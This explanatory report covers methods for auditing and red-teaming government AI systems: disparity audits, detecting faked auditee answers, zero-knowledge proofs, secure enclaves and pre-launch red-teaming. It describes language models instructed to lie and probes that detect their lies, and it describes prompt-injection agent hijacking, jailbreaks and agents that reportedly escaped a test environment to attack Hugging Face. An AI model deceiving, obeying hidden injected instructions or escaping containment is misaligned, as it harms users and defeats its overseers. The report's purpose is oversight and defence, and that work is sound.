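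*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports a contrary result. It describes a synthetic test set, built with the help of outside data, for testing models when no single dataset contains people's protected traits. The fairness metrics from this set closely matched those from real data. Both findings can be true, since the quality of synthetic data depends on the generator and the task. But an auditor who holds only the synthetic records can't tell whether they are faithful or misleading. The agency could check by computing the gap on the real data, but then it might as well publish the real gap with a little noise added.

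Auditors sometimes have records but no predictions and no way to query the model, so they build a copy of it. La Quadrature du Net did something similar in 2023 for CNAF's score and tested its copy on made-up typical households. In the simulations, copies gave results as reliable as the real model's predictions for the same number of audited people. But the auditor also needs records to train the copy. For the parole model, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records than the researchers had to get 90% of estimates within the benchmark range. The simulated auditor knew the type of model and its settings, which real auditors of secret systems rarely know. A copy also leaves out programming mistakes in the real system, such as OxRec's swapped formulas.

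### Trading access against data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who lacks one resource can make up for it with another. They simultaneously varied how far the auditor could see into a model, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power was available.

The simulated auditor was itself a small neural network, called a probe, which the researchers trained to do the audit. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer, and further levels added the hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured computing power by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64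 times.

Researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that answer yes or no) with gaps of different sizes between two groups, and gave a probe between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap. Extra queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, except with the smaller probes. Using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small benefit of seeing inside is expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, which are already visible.

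The benefit of computing power is probably specific to this design. The probe needed a fairly large network to learn from examples how to estimate a gap from a list of queries. A human auditor with a few thousand records can subtract one percentage from another on a pocket calculator.

### Catching faked answers

All the results so far assume that the auditee hands over genuine answers. A dishonest auditee doesn't need to change many. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proved a lower limit:

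answers to change ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, an agency can hide a gap that is 0.01 over the limit by changing two answers. In the example with two groups of 500 and a gap of 0.07, an agency that had to stay below 0.05 could pass by changing 10 of its 1,000 answers.

Godinot and colleagues give an example of this risk, citing a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. According to the report, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what came up, which was cheaper than screening all its advertisements.

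Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could recognise faked answers. For each query, the simulated developer reported either the model's real response or its response to a similar input that led to the opposite answer. The researchers measured how well the probe told fake answers from honest ones using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the OxRec studies. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, no better than chance, and neither more queries nor a larger probe helped.

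Access to internals helped. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle hidden layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of the input the model really received. Even with these gains, the average was only about 0.69, so an auditor who could see every layer would still often have mistaken a fake answer for an honest one.

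An auditor who already knows some of the right answers doesn't have to judge by appearances. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, showed how to use knowledge of what a plausible set of answers looks like to estimate whether someone has tampered with the set received. Godinot and colleagues mix in check queries whose true answers the auditor has obtained separately. If the auditee changes m of n answers, and each of k check queries has a probability q of passing as an ordinary one, then

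P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

If 10 of 1,000 answers were changed and the checks were perfectly disguised, 50 checks would expose the fraud about 40% of the time, and 200 checks would expose it about 87% of the time.

For a government system, the obvious source of check queries is decisions people have already received. An auditor could collect decision letters from claimants, enter the same details, and see whether the system gives the same result. Testers also know the right answers in advance when they supply their own photographs of known people, as in the UK's test of police facial recognition.

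Godinot and colleagues make cheating harder still by hiding which queries count. The auditee must answer a much larger set of queries than the auditor needs and commit to those answers. The auditor then retrieves only the needed answers using private information retrieval, an encryption method that lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one. Since the auditee doesn't know which answers matter, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing, which makes it more likely to be caught by a check query. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's internals but must be able to compel the auditee to take part. The method doesn't prove that the audited model is the one in daily use.

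### Detecting lies in language models

An auditor may want to know whether a chatbot gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

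| Average AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The hidden layer nearest the output gave almost all of the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. On average, the probe scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts and that layer than with 3,000 transcripts without it. With the text alone, it scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, the one model for which extra data could make up for missing layers.

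The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. These included denying knowledge of a dangerous subject, choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about one, and giving a false self-description. With all layers and the most data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and for the multiple-choice lies it was no better than chance on two of the three models tested. More training data often made these results worse, and more access also did for some lies, perhaps because the probe learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor who reports that a lie detector is 99% accurate should therefore say which lies it was tested on, and an agency shouldn't treat a clean result as evidence that its chatbot is honest in general.

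### How well the 2024 claim has held up

The newer results favour the defenders of black-box auditing when the task is measuring disparities between groups. Large and complete records with genuine predictions are enough, and seeing inside the system adds little. But mathbabe's argument relies on such records being available, and agencies often refuse to provide them. Rotterdam, for example, never released the outcomes of its investigations.

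Casper and colleagues were right that an auditee who knows the tests can manipulate them, and Goyal and colleagues' experiment shows that predictions alone reveal little of this. Cen and Alur describe black-box results as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the answers come from the real system. White-box access can expose fake answers, but so can checking them against independently known answers. For detecting lies, the results support examining the model's internals, although examining one layer worked nearly as well as examining all of them.

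Neither study tested the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' case, which concerns rare failures that ordinary test cases don't trigger. A gap between groups is an average over many people, so even a good estimate of it is little help in finding the one input that makes a system fail.

### What to ask for

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors can bargain with companies, accepting less access in return for more data or computing power. An auditor who wants to measure a disparity can give up access to the model's internals, but should insist on data covering enough people in each group, scores calculated from complete data, and the outcomes needed to tell right decisions from wrong ones. An auditor who suspects tampering should ask for real past decisions from a source the agency doesn't control.

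For a commercial chatbot, the auditor could ask for access to a single hidden layer. The supplier can provide this through an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the supplier's computers, without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues call an interface that can run any analysis of this kind "de facto white-box access". They warn that some internal signals could let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, so they propose a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

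The auditor should decide what question the audit will answer before discussing the terms of access. Otherwise the agency can offer a lot of whatever data is easiest to release, such as a million anonymous predictions, even if the auditor is worried about fake data.

These exchange rates come from simple cases and could be quite different for a national benefits system. Zaccour and colleagues studied yes-or-no predictions and two groups at a time, and assumed that the auditor knew each person's race and actual outcome. Many agencies don't record race, and recorded outcomes can be biased, since records of reoffending depend on whom the police choose to arrest. Goyal and colleagues' experiments on gaps and faked answers used artificial data and classifiers with only five inputs.

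Goyal and colleagues' measure of access also covers only the layers of a model. It leaves out source code, documents and conversations with staff, and the Dutch inspectors could not have found all of OxRec's defects without these.

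## Can cryptography or secure hardware replace trust in the auditor?

An auditor who sends test cases to a secret system can't be sure that the same system decides real cases. The public can't check what the auditor saw, so it has to trust the result. Two technologies could help with both problems. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program on data that even the computer's owner can't read. Ideally, the auditor learns only the answer to an agreed question, and the agency can't swap in a better model for the test.

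Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an audit should protect the auditor's test cases as well as the developer's model. They cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software recognised the official emissions test and weakened the pollution controls at other times. Auditors usually send their test cases to the developer's own servers and must rely on the developer's assurance that nobody keeps a copy.

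### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, an early system of this kind for modern neural networks. A city could use the same procedure to audit a welfare score.

The city first publishes a commitment to its model and its records. A commitment is a short code that software computes from a file and a secret random number:

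commitment = Commit(file, random number)

Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the city can't find a different file that fits the same code. The random number matters most for simple models. Without it, someone who suspected that a score used ten small whole-number weights could try every combination until one produced the same code. ZkAudit also requires a proof that the committed model came from training on the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that this is much harder to prove than what a finished model does. An auditor who only wants to know how the model behaves can skip this proof.

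The auditor then proposes a test, which can be any calculation on the model and data, such as the difference between the share of women and the share of men that the model flags. The city has to read the test before agreeing to it, because a test could print out every record.

Next, the city runs the test on its own computers and returns the result with a proof. To make the proof, its software rewrites the whole calculation as equations that use only addition and multiplication. For example, to prove that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number, it shows that some r satisfies

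2a + c = 2bc + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

The software combines these equations into polynomials, and the auditor checks them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so for one such check

P(a false result passes) ≤ d ÷ number of possible points

The number of possible points typically has more than 70 digits, so the chance is negligible. Extra random terms in the polynomials stop the check from revealing anything about the model. Checking one of ZkAudit's proofs took about 10 milliseconds, and anyone can do it, so the public doesn't need to trust the auditor's arithmetic.

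Finally, when the city scores a real person, it can attach a proof that the committed model produced that score from that person's data. The claimant or a lawyer can check the proof against the commitment the city published before the audit.

The city must commit to its model before it sees the test cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knows the cases in advance can obtain a valid proof of over 99% accuracy for a model that gets fewer than 30% of new cases right. Six of the nine published schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. The auditor therefore needs fresh cases for every audit, which is expensive when the auditor must find out a person's true outcome for each one.

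### What the proofs cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the cost of the computing for several audits:

| Question | Size of the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How high does a recommender rank a given film, to within 5 percentage points? | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | 1,020 images | $108 |
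| How would the recommender behave if its inputs or settings had been different? | Two training runs on 900,188 ratings | $8,456 |

The sample sizes for the film audit follow from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error:

n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. To give these numbers, δ must have been 10%. Cutting the margin of error to a fifth takes 25 times as many samples and about 25 times as much work, because the developer has to prove the model's answer for each sample.

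Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 cost of the most expensive audit with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison makes the proofs look too cheap, because the $8,456 covers only the computing for a small film recommender, not the staff who decide what to test and what the result means.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, reduce the computation by not running the model on individual cases. They calculate an upper limit on the gap between two groups from the model's weights and statistics about the population, such as census averages. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. They estimate that an earlier method would have needed about four days for a network with 62,000 weights. If the statistics fit the people the agency actually scores, a low limit guarantees a small gap, but the gap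 may also be small when the limit is high.

Proofs are much harder to produce for large language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must run again for each token. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion weights, using the same proof system. It offers another method that takes milliseconds, but those proofs include some of the model's weights and internal values, so they give up part of the secrecy. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the secrecy and saves time by proving each layer separately, so that many computers can share the work.

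These limits matter less for many government systems, such as Rotterdam's decision trees and CNAF's logistic regression, which are tiny compared with a language model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits and spot checks for systems that answer requests continuously.

### A secure-enclave audit, step by step

Unlike a zero-knowledge audit, which relies on mathematics, an enclave relies on hardware. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements so that nobody else can forge them. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two organisations that don't trust each other can use an enclave to run a test.

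One side starts an enclave, typically on a rented cloud computer. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges. Both sides then request an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. It contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects. For this to work, the program's source should be public, and everyone who builds it should get the same hash.

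The agency sends its model to the enclave and the auditor sends the test cases, both encrypted. Each side reviews the code the other wants to run. The code's owner can hide secret passages, and the software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result they agreed to share.

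*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, test program and test data to the result, and publishes it in the log. This lets outsiders check whether two models were given the same test cases while the cases stay secret.

Their prototype was expensive because its enclave ran on ordinary processors rather than on the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the processors without an enclave to the GPU.

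Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. The largest models need several GPUs, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the encryption now extends to the links between them. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that such an enclave normally slows a model by 5–7%. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave in which the think tank Pour Demain tested a model with about 744 billion weights. Recording the model's internal signals raised the slowdown to 33–38%, mainly because the recording tool turned off a standard shortcut. An auditor therefore doesn't need to receive the weights to get the kind of internal access that helped Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditor detect lies.

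| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties must trust | Standard cryptography and the software that implements it | The chip's manufacturer, the host and the software in the enclave |
| Can the auditor hide the test cases? | Not in the schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed | Yes |
| Cost for a large language model | Minutes of computing per token, if the weights stay secret | Normally 5–7% slower |

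### What an enclave's signature is worth

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's enclaves, points out that an attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, not that the code is correct. If the Dutch probation service had run OxRec in an enclave, every attestation would have confirmed that the software with the swapped formulas was running as installed.

The signature may also cover less than it seems to. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's review of a system that processes private messages in enclaves. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Some would have let an insider interfere with the enclave while its attestation still looked valid, because the hash left out some files the system loaded. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed the serious problems before launch.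 An agency's enclave would need a similar review, so the public would have to trust those reviewers.

An enclave's security also depends on where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that two attacks published in 2025 can extract secrets from enclaves, but only if the attacker can tamper with the hardware. An enclave in the agency's own server room therefore gives the auditor's test cases weaker protection than one in a guarded data centre whose owner has no stake in the audit. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concluded in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

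### Tying the audited model to the one in use

An agency could pass an audit with one model and run another the next day. Testing the live system from outside won't reliably reveal the switch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that works in general for detecting a secretly substituted model when the supplier is determined to hide it. It rated secure hardware enclaves the most robust option.

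In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the live system also runs in an enclave, which checks the model's hash against the published audit and does not start if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit result. With zero-knowledge proofs, the agency has to prove that each decision came from the model it committed to.

If proving every decision takes too much computation, an auditor can demand proofs for a random sample. Suppose the agency uses a different model for a share f of its cases, and finalizes its records before it learns which k decisions the auditor will pick. The chance of detection is then 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 300 checks, an auditor has a 95% chance of catching a substitution that affects 1% of cases, but only a 26% chance if it affects 0.1%. The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the caseload. *OATH* (2024) uses this property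 to check a model's fairness on the queries it has already answered. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, apply random checks to commercial language models and report that these reduce the number of requests the service can handle by under 1%. Sampling protects the public as a whole, but someone whose case the auditor didn't pick still can't tell which model decided it.

An agency could get some of the benefit now, at almost no cost, by publishing a dated cryptographic commitment to each version of its software. An inspector with a legal right of access could check years later whether the version history is genuine. This would help in cases like OxRec, where the inspectorate needed that history to learn how long the errors had existed.

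### What neither method can show

A cryptographic proof doesn't show that the records behind it are accurate. ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data, as its developers acknowledge, and it doesn't catch honest mistakes either. When Dutch probation officers counted volunteers as employed, a proof could have shown only that OxRec processed that answer as programmed.

The auditor also has to choose the right property to test. A model proven to flag equal shares of women and men may still be wrong more often about women. Calculations on a model cannot show what the probation service taught its officers about OxRec, or how much weight the officers gave its scores.

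Enclaves and zero-knowledge audits make it harder to investigate unexpected findings. The Dutch inspectors found OxRec's six-month error by reading the source code, and an auditor who could only request tests would have had no reason to look for it. With either method, the auditor can ask for another test, but must first think of it and then get the auditee to approve it. In the pilots that Trask and colleagues describe, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

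Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of the trust that an auditor will keep secrets and calculate correctly, but not trust in the auditor's judgement. They are most useful when the law doesn't let an auditor see a system, or when many people need to check a result for themselves. An inspector who can already read a welfare formula and its records gains little from a cryptographic proof about them.

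### Pilots with public bodies

As of early December 2026, no published audit of a government's own AI system appears to have relied on a zero-knowledge proof or a secure enclave. Public bodies have taken part in enclave pilots, but as testers of companies' models.

The first was a rehearsal in 2024 between the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, describes the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, an old public one, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side put any secrets at risk. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the run took under two hours and that Anthropic could read the institute's test code. The institute could see the model's architecture, according to Bucknall and colleagues,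 so the secrecy was incomplete on both sides.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first enclave tests to use a real commercial model and unpublished test cases. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context, and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the industry body MLCommons. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

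The testers still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users as long as the host and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them, but here the host was Google, whose model was under test. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Some of the model's code was secret and was never checked against the approved operations, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. The pilot therefore protects better against an accidental leak of the test cases than against a host determined to read them. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all these gaps and plan to revisit them.

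*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the model that scores grant applications in a secure enclave and giving the evidence to applicants and appeal boards. It proposes an enclave partly because zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for language models of the size needed.

The law may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. In a 2023 pilot for the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups against extremist content online, researchers used OpenMined's software to study the video platform Dailymotion without seeing its data. They found that its recommendations did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. But Dailymotion had to approve the question first, and Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to early 2025, the model owner could refuse any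 question. They suggest legislation to make owners cooperate with important research. Without a similar legal duty, a government agency could refuse an awkward test however good the cryptography is.

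## How is a government AI system red-teamed before launch?

A red team looks for a system's worst cases by acting as an attacker, a cheat or a confused member of the public would, whereas most of the audits described so far measure how a system treats ordinary cases. The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which red pieces represented the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025).

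The UK's GOV.UK Chat shows how a government can test its own system. The chatbot answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and much else, using only the guidance on the government's website. It searches the guidance for relevant passages, and a commercial language model writes an answer from them. One guardrail (a filter for unsuitable text) checks the question, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service team that built the chatbot, describes this design.

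### Deciding what to attack

Red-teaming starts with a threat model. For a benefits chatbot, it might include a teenager who wants an embarrassing screenshot and a fraudster who wants to know which claims attract checks. They call for different tests, because the teenager has one evening and the public website, while the fraudster may have months and perhaps a friend inside the agency. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) lists eight lessons, the first of which is to understand what the system can do and where people will use it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a taxonomy that gives common names to the kinds of attack, such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which alters an input so that the model misjudges it.

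The threat model should come with a list of what counts as a failure. Otherwise the testers and developers will argue about it after the test, when the developers have a launch date to meet. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) provides such a list in "test packets", which describe unsafe behaviour for each application and task.

Next, the team specifies which version of the system it will test. In October 2025, DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, published a record of GOV.UK Chat that gives the exact dated identifier of its language model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. But the chatbot searches about 100,000 pages of guidance, which change daily, so to repeat an attack a month later, testers would also need a saved copy of those pages, the model's standing instructions and the guardrail settings.

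The team also has to decide whether to test the model alone or together with its data, tools and staff. The US General Services Administration (GSA) supplies AI tools to other federal agencies. It tests a model first without standing instructions, then with normal ones, and then with instructions designed to make it misbehave, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Comparing the results shows how much of the good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the instructions.

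Testing a model alone can't reveal faults in the connections between a system's parts. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. When software advises officials, the officials are part of the system. A red team that tested only OxRec's software would have missed that the screen showed Dutch probation officers the score just before asking for their own judgement.

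CSET also notes that some forms of red-teaming are unsuited to systems other than generative AI, or have not yet been tried on them. A welfare scoring system accepts only a fixed set of facts, so an attacker can't manipulate it with clever wording. Its testers would instead try to lower a score by misreporting facts that nobody verifies, or play an employee who wants to get a relative off the list.

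### From attack to launch decision

The agency then recruits testers whose skills match those of the people in the threat model, and the testers attack the system. With a chatbot, a tester typically tries an approach, reads the response and adjusts. Software can run thousands of variations of an approach that a tester finds promising. Bullwinkel reports that automation helps cover more risks but human testers remain crucial, and that testers can break a system without access to the model's internals.

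For each finding, the testers record the version, the exact input, the output, how severe the harm would be and how often the failure recurs when the test is repeated. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack may fail once and work the next time. An attack that works only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). A low success rate is therefore reassuring about accidents, but not about an attacker who can keep trying without penalty.

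Developers then fix what they can, starting with the most serious findings. The Government Digital Service scores its chatbot on six criteria, including factual accuracy and "reputational safety", and wants each change to improve at least one without making another worse. It also avoids fixes aimed at particular questions, because the chatbot covers too many topics for that to work. Both rules make sense for red-team findings too. Users can get around a filter that blocks one phrase by rewording it, and a filter that blocks every mention of violence will turn away someone asking what help exists for victims of domestic abuse.

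The retest therefore has to include the original attack, variations on it, and ordinary questions. It also has to repeat the attack enough times that a run of failures is unlikely to be chance. Suppose an attack worked in 20% of tries before the fix and fails five times in a row afterwards. If the fix did nothing, this would still happen 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). It takes 14 failures in a row to bring that figure below 5%. For an attack that worked 2% of the time, it takes 149.

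Finally, the red team reports to the person who authorises the launch. A useful report lists the fixes, the remaining failures and the untested parts of the threat model. Majumdar and colleagues warn that without a process for tracking failures, fixing them and checking the fixes, red-teaming is done only for show.

GOV.UK Chat went through this cycle more than once. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), published as the first public pilot began, disclosed that internal tests had produced jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into giving inappropriate or harmful answers. The developers had strengthened the guardrails in response, but acknowledged that jailbreaks were still possible. Before the second pilot, the government's AI Security Institute and the testers who carried out the chatbot's IT Health Check, a security test, both attacked the system. DSIT's record states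 that both found it resilient overall, but neither could guarantee that every attack would fail.

In the second pilot, 641 people used the chatbot in an app for four weeks. Across both pilots, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the guardrails stopped all 508 attempted jailbreaks, about one for every 52 questions. That count would not include any jailbreak the team failed to notice. In March 2026 the team announced that it would open the chatbot to everyone who uses the app.

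Later changes can undo this work. The system takes almost 11 seconds on average to answer. Users found this acceptable but were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers, so the developers are considering showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest. That would require redesigning some of the guardrails, and the new ones would also need to be red-teamed.

### When the system can act

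If a system can send emails, change records or make payments, its threat model has to include outsiders who never use it directly. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, email or file that the system will read during its work, and the system may obey them. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. For example, anyone who can get a letter into a file could attack a benefits assistant that reads claimants' letters, and the victim could be a claimant who did nothing unusual.

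The test has to cover every tool and account the system can use. Testers must read a log of the system's actions as well as its answers, because an assistant could reply politely and correctly after forwarding somebody's file to a stranger. The severity of a finding depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the action. If an official has to approve each action, testers should also check whether officials read what they approve.

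Red-teaming requires a realistic but harmless test environment, with dummy accounts and simulated payments. The environment also has to be secure. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

The largest published government analysis of such attacks uses data from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI, analysed the results with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

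The models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was not true. An agency can save effort by starting with attacks that have already beaten the most robust models.

The Government Digital Service is already experimenting with AI that completes tasks for users. Its 508 blocked jailbreaks came from tests of a chatbot that could only answer questions, so they are weak evidence of how well an assistant with access to someone's tax account would withstand attacks.

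### Keeping secrets during the test

A red team needs to see how the system fails, and this often requires working with sensitive material. Each way of protecting that material either makes the test less realistic or limits who can learn from the results.

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented records | Everyone whose data the agency holds | Invented cases are tidier than real files, and can't show whether the system leaks a real person's data |
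| De-identified records | People's names and other direct identifiers | Removing dates, places and rare conditions also removes details that might confuse the system |
| A separate copy of the system | The live service and its users | The copy may lack live connections, current data and the staff who would notice an attack |
| Masked model names | The comparison, from testers' preconceptions | Testers can't exploit a model's known weaknesses, as a real attacker would |
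| Cleared testers | Classified data and methods | The pool is small, and its members may think alike |
| Delayed disclosure | Users, until the developers fix the flaw | Other agencies with the same flaw don't hear of it |

Using both invented cases and de-identified records makes these drawbacks easier to manage. A large group can work with the invented cases while a few cleared testers try the most promising attacks on the de-identified records. People who handle real files should write the invented cases and include the contradictions, abbreviations and missing pages they see every day.

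The best protection is to keep secrets out of the system. GOV.UK Chat's developers remove document types likely to contain personal data before the chatbot can search them. The chatbot's model also runs as a private instance in the government's own cloud account, so only people with access to that account can see what users type.

At the other extreme, some tests are classified. The US National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with xAI's Grok that it did not find with some others, including Anthropic's Claude. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) made this public more than a year later, citing unnamed sources.

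If disclosure is delayed, the agency and the red team should agree on an end date before anyone knows how embarrassing the findings are. The red team can usually publish the number and general kind of failures immediately and withhold only the inputs that caused them. CSET points out that public disclosure of flaws is already essential to software security.

### The Defense Department's medical exercise

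In autumn 2024, the US Defense Department tested three popular language models for possible use in military medicine, both to summarise clinical notes and to give medical advice as a chatbot. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university. They produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) confirms these figures.

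The department ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. A spokesperson described the design in DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). Volunteer testers acted out realistic situations with fictional patients, such as summarising a patient's record or asking for clinical advice. The organisers hid the models' names from the testers and kept the testers anonymous. Reviewers inside and outside the department had checked the plans beforehand.

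Clinicians were a good choice for this task because they spot errors that a security expert would miss, such as a summary that leaves out a drug allergy. Anonymity probably also helped, since junior staff may hesitate to criticise a tool that their superiors want. But using fictional patients limited the testing of summaries, because real clinical notes are often long, repetitive and inconsistent with one another.

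The 800 findings average about four per tester. The department called them potential vulnerabilities and biases but did not publish how many were severe, how many were duplicates or how many came from each model. The spokesperson mentioned demographic bias but gave hardly any details, and would not identify the models.

The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future suppliers, and into a playbook so that its other branches could run similar exercises. The datasets could remain useful even though newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. But suppliers who obtain the test cases can train their models to pass them, so the department has a good reason not to publish them all. It has less reason to withhold a summary of the kinds of error that doctors found. In February 2026, a team member was still presenting practical lessons from the project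 at an event for government staff, according to Future Ethics' *Partnership for Public Service Event*.

### NIST's unpublished report

NIST also ran its exercise with Humane Intelligence, in two rounds. In September and October 2024, any adult living in the United States could enter an online qualifier, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in deliberately harmless settings. A meal planner was not supposed to give dangerous food advice, a travel adviser was not supposed to make factual errors or plan impossible trips, and a film and television guide was not supposed to reveal spoilers. The organisers describe both rounds in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025).

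The second round took place at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in late October. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers. Two teams used a dedicated test interface to attack systems that four companies had volunteered, looking for failures in six risk categories from NIST's framework for generative AI. They also had to judge whether the framework was useful to a red team.

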